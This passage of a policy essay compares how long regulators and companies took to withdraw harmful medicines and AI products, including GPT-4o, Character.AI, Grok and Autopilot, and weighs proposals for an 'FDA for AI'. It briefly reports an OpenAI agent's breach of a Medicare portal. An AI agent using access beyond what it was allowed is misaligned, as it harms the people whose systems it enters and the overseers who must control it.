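| Replika in Italy | About January 2023 | None of injury | 2 February 2023 | By 3 March 2023, temporarily | Weeks | Does not apply | Garante |
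| Elixir Sulfanilamide | 11 October 1937 | Mid-October 1937 | Mid-October 1937 | Autumn 1937 | Weeks | Weeks | Maker and FDA |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | August 2025 | None | January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | Under 6 months | Does not apply | OpenAI |
| Character.AI for under-18s | October 2024 | None | November 2025 | 25 November 2025 | 13 months | Does not apply | Character.AI |
| Bendectin, US | 1980 or earlier | None | None | June 1983 | At least 3 years | Does not apply | Maker, facing lawsuits |
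| Tesla Autopilot | May 2016 | September 2017 | December 2023 | January 2026, new US cars only | More than 9 years | More than 8 years | NHTSA for the recall, Tesla for the end of sale |
| Propoxyphene, Britain | 1980 or earlier | 1985 | 1985 | December 2007 | At least 27 years | About 22 years | British regulator |
| Phenylpropanolamine | 1969 | 19 October 2000 | 6 November 2000 | November 2000 | 31 years | 18 days to the FDA's request | Makers, at the FDA's request |
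| Propoxyphene, US | 1978 or earlier | About 1979 for overdose; 2010 for heart effects | About 1979 | November 2010 | At least 32 years | About 31 years for overdose; days for heart effects | Makers, at the FDA's request |
| Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup | 1860 | 1905 | 1905 | 1915 | 55 years | 10 years | New York, Congress and the maker |
| Acetaminophen | 1977 or earlier | 1977 | 1998: first liver warning | None | Does not apply | Does not apply | FDA |
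| Grok's image tool | December 2025 or earlier | 26 January 2026 | 10 January 2026 | None | Does not apply | Does not apply | X, Indonesia and Malaysia |

The table leaves out triclosan and oral phenylephrine because the FDA objected to the lack of evidence for their safety or benefit, not to a known injury.

### Six explanations

A distinctive injury makes it easier to prove the cause. The short delays for the elixir and Cruise fit this explanation, and so do the long delays for phenylpropanolamine and the soothing syrup, whose victims seemed to have ordinary strokes or childhood illnesses. Character.AI does not fit, because public pressure can force a decision before anyone has proof. The company ended open-ended chat for under-18s within 13 months, even though suicide has many causes and nobody had established that the chatbot contributed to a suicide.

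The burden of proof matters because it decides who has to wait while the two sides argue, as the contrast between Cruise and Autopilot showed. Bendectin was an exception, because nobody proved it harmful, but lawsuits made it too costly to defend and its maker withdrew it about three years after the early reports.

California and Italy acted within weeks because they had the power to suspend. In 1937 the FDA had no such power over a poisonous elixir, but it still recovered nearly all of it because the product's name broke the law and the maker cooperated. The power to suspend therefore matters most against a company that wants to keep selling. Officials also have to be willing to use it. The Secretary of Health and Human Services could have suspended propoxyphene's approval as an imminent hazard, but the FDA preferred warnings.

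A shortage of staff explains much of the delay in the review of over-the-counter drugs, but not why propoxyphene stayed on the market so long in the United States. The FDA examined it repeatedly and decided to keep it on sale, so more staff would have helped only if they had judged the evidence differently.

Makers of popular products have more to lose from a withdrawal, and they can pay for studies, lawyers and lobbying. This fits the syrup and Autopilot. But phenylpropanolamine was also very popular when the FDA asked companies to stop selling it, and most of them did so that month. They could keep their customers by selling the same products with a different decongestant.

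That suggests substitutes are important, and the GPT-4o update supports this, since OpenAI had the previous version ready. But propoxyphene is strong evidence against it. Doctors in both countries had other painkillers that worked at least as well, yet regulators left the drug on sale for decades after accepting that it was dangerous. Bendectin had no approved substitute and left the market much sooner. Patients lose less from a withdrawal when there is a good substitute, but the people making the decision may give that loss little weight.

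Of the six factors, the distinctiveness of the injury best explains the time from first signal to recognition. After recognition, the delay seems to depend more on how much those who can order or carry out the withdrawal would lose from it.

A seventh explanation, which may be as good as the others, is that officials were often slow when they could attribute the harm to how people used the product. The FDA treated propoxyphene deaths as a problem of overdose, and acetaminophen damages the liver mainly above the labelled dose. Federal investigators partly blamed an inattentive driver for the first known fatal Autopilot crash in the United States. AI companies can often make the same argument, because a chatbot responds to what people type. X first responded to the Grok images by threatening the users who made illegal ones.

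### Detecting and proving harm from AI

A drug company usually learns of an injury only if a patient or doctor reports it. A chatbot company may have the whole conversation on file and can search millions of others for the same fault. This could make detection much faster, but only if the company looks, because conversations are private and outsiders cannot search them. OpenAI took 54 days to document its agent's breach of the Medicare portal, even though it had the records.

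Some people will not know that an AI system has affected them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) distinguishes the users of AI systems, often employers, banks or police forces, from the people subjected to them. Patients generally know which medicine they took, but a job applicant may never learn that software rejected the application, or whose model the software used. *Safe before sale* (2023), from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, recommends that companies tell people which model a product is built on, and that every company involved disclose incidents, including near misses. This would help investigators notice when injuries from several products have the same source.

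Proof is likely to be harder for AI than it was for medicines. Drug regulators can test a drug against an agreed measure, such as a fall in blood pressure. The AI Now Institute points out that makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to test, and that a system that works in controlled conditions may fail in ordinary use. "Use" is also a much vaguer measure of exposure than a dose. One person asks a chatbot to correct spreadsheets and another talks to it every night about wanting to die, but a survey might count both simply as users.

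AI products also change while researchers study them. The Yale team took 55 months to recruit stroke patients for its study of phenylpropanolamine, which remained the same chemical throughout. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay discussed below, puts the life of an AI model at 10 to 15 months. At that rate, a company would replace its model about four or five times in 55 months, and could reasonably object that a study of that length described products it no longer sold.

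### Deciding and removing

Officials deciding on a withdrawal have to weigh harm against benefit, and for AI they often know little about either. The AI Now Institute stresses the lack of evidence about AI's specific benefits. Medicines also have a second check that AI mostly lacks. The institute notes that doctors and insurers can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug that the FDA has been too lenient about.

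General-purpose products have one advantage at this stage, because a company can remove a single feature or exclude one group of users and leave the rest of the service running. But this also tempts companies to settle for a partial measure that does not fix the fault.

A company can remove or fix a faulty model very quickly when the model runs on the company's own computers or can be updated remotely. OpenAI replaced the faulty GPT-4o update in about a day, and Tesla's software update reached nearly 99% of the recalled cars. Removal may be impossible once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky asks how anyone could "recall bytes". The Ada Lovelace Institute wants hosting websites to have a duty to take down harmful models, which would stop new downloads from those sites but not the use of existing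 copies. Those copies are harder to track than the missing bottles of elixir that FDA inspectors could count in 1937, because anyone who has the weights can copy them for free.

Frequent replacement creates a different problem, because a model may leave the market before anyone has settled whether it was harmful. Suppose a company releases a new model every year, and users report a fault in the first one six months after its release. The company retires that model on schedule six months later, so the signal-to-withdrawal delay is half a year, which would be among the shortest in the table. If the next four models have the same fault, people remain exposed for another four years. For AI, investigators should therefore also record when the fault itself disappeared.

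### What a short delay costs with a billion users

The formula for excess cases shows why delays that would be short for a medicine could be serious for AI. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot that adds a risk of one serious injury per million users a year:

**1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 excess cases a year**

The total reaches 600 in about seven months. The invented drug in the first section took six years to injure as many people, although its risk to each user was ten times as high.

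Such a small risk might also be undetectable. If 10 in 100,000 people have the same injury each year for other reasons, the billion users would have 100,000 cases without the chatbot and 101,000 with it. A case-control study would need about 310,000 patients and as many controls for a 1% increase to be barely statistically significant, assuming half the controls used the chatbot. If the injury almost never had other causes, however, doctors would probably notice a few dozen cases.

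If a product causes 1,000 injuries a year, withdrawing it one day sooner prevents about three of them, even if no one ever proves the cause.

### The case for an "FDA for AI"

Premarket approval could keep a dangerous product from reaching a billion people at all. Its successes do not appear in a table of withdrawals. Javorsky, who works at the Future of Life Institute, recalls that Frances Kelsey received an application to sell thalidomide in 1960, during her first month as a reviewer at the FDA. Kelsey refused to approve it because the company had not supplied adequate evidence of safety. In other countries the drug severely injured an estimated 10,000 or more children. Javorsky wants developers of the most powerful AI systems to have to prove safety in the same way.

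The Ada Lovelace Institute came to a similar view after interviewing 20 experts and reviewing the literature. It compared foundation models (general-purpose models) with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices and concluded that the models were at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. It recommended approval before sale, outside audits, and a duty on developers to restrict, suspend or retire a model found to be harmful. It also recommended giving the regulator as much funding as aviation or medicines regulators receive. The history of over-the-counter drugs supports that level of funding, because an approval system without enough staff would delay good and bad models alike.

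In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Lindsey (2026) describes a weakness of the 1906 Food and Drugs Act, which left the government to prove harm after a product was on sale. Lindsey finds a similar weakness in S.B. 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess their models' risks, but not to show the government that the models were safe. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained with about 3% of that computing power, yet on one test it beat leading models released only a few months earlier.

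Lindsey compares this threshold to the 1906 Act, which focused on a medicine's ingredients instead of its effects. The criticism also applies to SB 53, which California passed later. But Lindsey does not assume that stricter rules are always better. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and limited the vehicles to two miles an hour in towns. Horse-drawn carriage operators and railway companies had lobbied for it.

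Some researchers doubt that the drug model suits general-purpose AI. The AI Now Institute, which takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, thinks FDA-style checks would work best on particular applications. Testers can define what a product for reading X-rays should do, but nobody can list in advance all the harms that might come from the model underneath. For those models, the institute suggests financial regulation as a better guide, because financial regulators deal with risks to a whole system. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that it is hard to define the product a licence would cover, that some risks are too uncertain to estimate, and that many companies may share responsibility for one system. They hope better testing and experience with other kinds of regulation could overcome some of these problems.

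Testing before sale has another limit, since it would have stopped the elixir but probably not phenylpropanolamine. Likewise, testers could probably catch a chatbot that readily encourages self-harm, but not one that raises the suicide rate by 1%. Requiring approval before sale would therefore reduce the number of obvious failures but do little to shorten the longest delays.

### The cost of making people wait

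*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that excessive caution also kills people. The FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that this delay and similar ones caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials get the blame if a drug they approved injures someone, but hardly ever if people die because a drug was not approved, so they have a reason to be too slow. The essay also warns that large companies could afford the paperwork more easily than start-ups, and that requiring approval for AI might violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

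The argument about officials' incentives is persuasive, and even supporters of approval accept part of it. Javorsky reports that new drug approvals per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and considers regulators' growing caution a major cause. The Ada Lovelace Institute also acknowledges that high compliance costs could favour existing large companies.

The essay's other arguments are weaker. It contrasts the short lives of AI models with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug, but that figure starts at the first discovery, so it includes the company's own research. People waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the old one, so they lose only the improvement. On free speech, the judge in the Character.AI case declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech, and the question remains open.

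Whether approval saves lives depends on how often it catches a serious fault. Suppose each new model would prevent one more death per million users a year than its predecessor, and a review delays its release by two months. With a billion users, each review would lead to about 167 additional deaths. If a faulty model would cause 600 deaths before its removal, reviews save lives overall only if more than 28% of them stop such a model. Halving the delay would halve that percentage. Nobody knows the real figures, and much of the disagreement about approval comes from different guesses about them.

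### What the US government did in 2026

The Trump administration has rejected licensing but has also acted much like a licensing authority. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like drugs. On 2 June the president signed a milder order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

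Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026). By 1 July the government had relaxed the controls and Anthropic had restored access (Fortune, 2026).

Export controls removed two American models from use faster than any authority acted in the cases above, although they are not a general power to withdraw unsafe products. The government cited security concerns, not injuries. If the danger was real, this was a quick, reversible step that slow regulators seldom took with medicines. But on 18 June four members of Congress from both parties were still asking for the legal basis, the technical evaluations and the conditions for restoring access, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency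 on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether this was a successful precaution or a mistaken withdrawal like Bendectin's.

Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Both companies called the government's measures excessive, according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing that no law authorises, and that a president could use them to punish enemies. The think tank accepts that the government may need a temporary power to restrict models, but wants public disclosure and court review.

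In July the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said "There will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS, 2026, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*). The government finalised its voluntary testing rules in August but had not published them by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The president's new AI task force might let the industry set up its own safety standards body (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). It has also given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

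*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that Congress is considering. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Requirement before release | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government safety standards | Government staff inside the companies |
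| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. In that time, companies would release and retire many models, and the hypothetical chatbot above would injure 1,500 people. A separate bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). An emergency power would do little about harms whose cause is in dispute, because officials would first have to agree that there was an emergency.

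### What to expect from different kinds of harm

The first restriction will probably come within days or weeks if one or two cases are enough to reveal a fault and a single company can correct it cheaply on its own computers. Examples of such faults include a bad update, a tool that undresses people in photographs and a driverless car that drags someone along the road. If the company resisted, a permit system or an emergency power would make quick action more likely. The first restriction may still be inadequate, as it was with Grok.

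If AI slightly increases a common problem, such as depression, suicide or missed diagnoses, people will probably dispute the cause of the increase for years. Companies and legislators may protect children or require warnings within a year or two, as they did with companion chatbots, while adults keep the service. The delay could be as long for unfair hiring software, because each rejection looks ordinary and the applicant may not know that software was used. Access to the companies' records could shorten these delays.

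If a harmful model's weights are public, people may never stop using it completely, however quickly officials recognise the danger. If officials fear a catastrophe, they may act within hours on secret evidence, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. Acting this way would also make a mistake more likely.

These conclusions warrant only modest confidence. The expectation of quick action rests on five cases: the elixir, Cruise, Replika, the GPT-4o update and Grok. Companies or authorities restricted all five products within weeks, if Grok's delay is counted from December 2025. The cases are not a random sample, because they all attracted unusual attention, and their faults are easy to recognise as obvious in hindsight. Even in a random sample, five out of five would be compatible with a true rate of quick action as low as 48%.

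The expectation of slow action has better support, because the Oxford review covered 462 medicines. But the middle half of those delays ranged from one year to 15, so a delay of "years" could be two years or twenty. The cases also can't show which explanation matters most, because six factors that are each either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and the table has only 14 rows. Two of those rows are about the same drug, and two are about versions of the same AI model.

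The AI cases are also too recent to include the longest delays. Autopilot went on sale in 2015, but the earliest chatbot case in the table began in 2023, so no chatbot case could yet have a delay of even four years.
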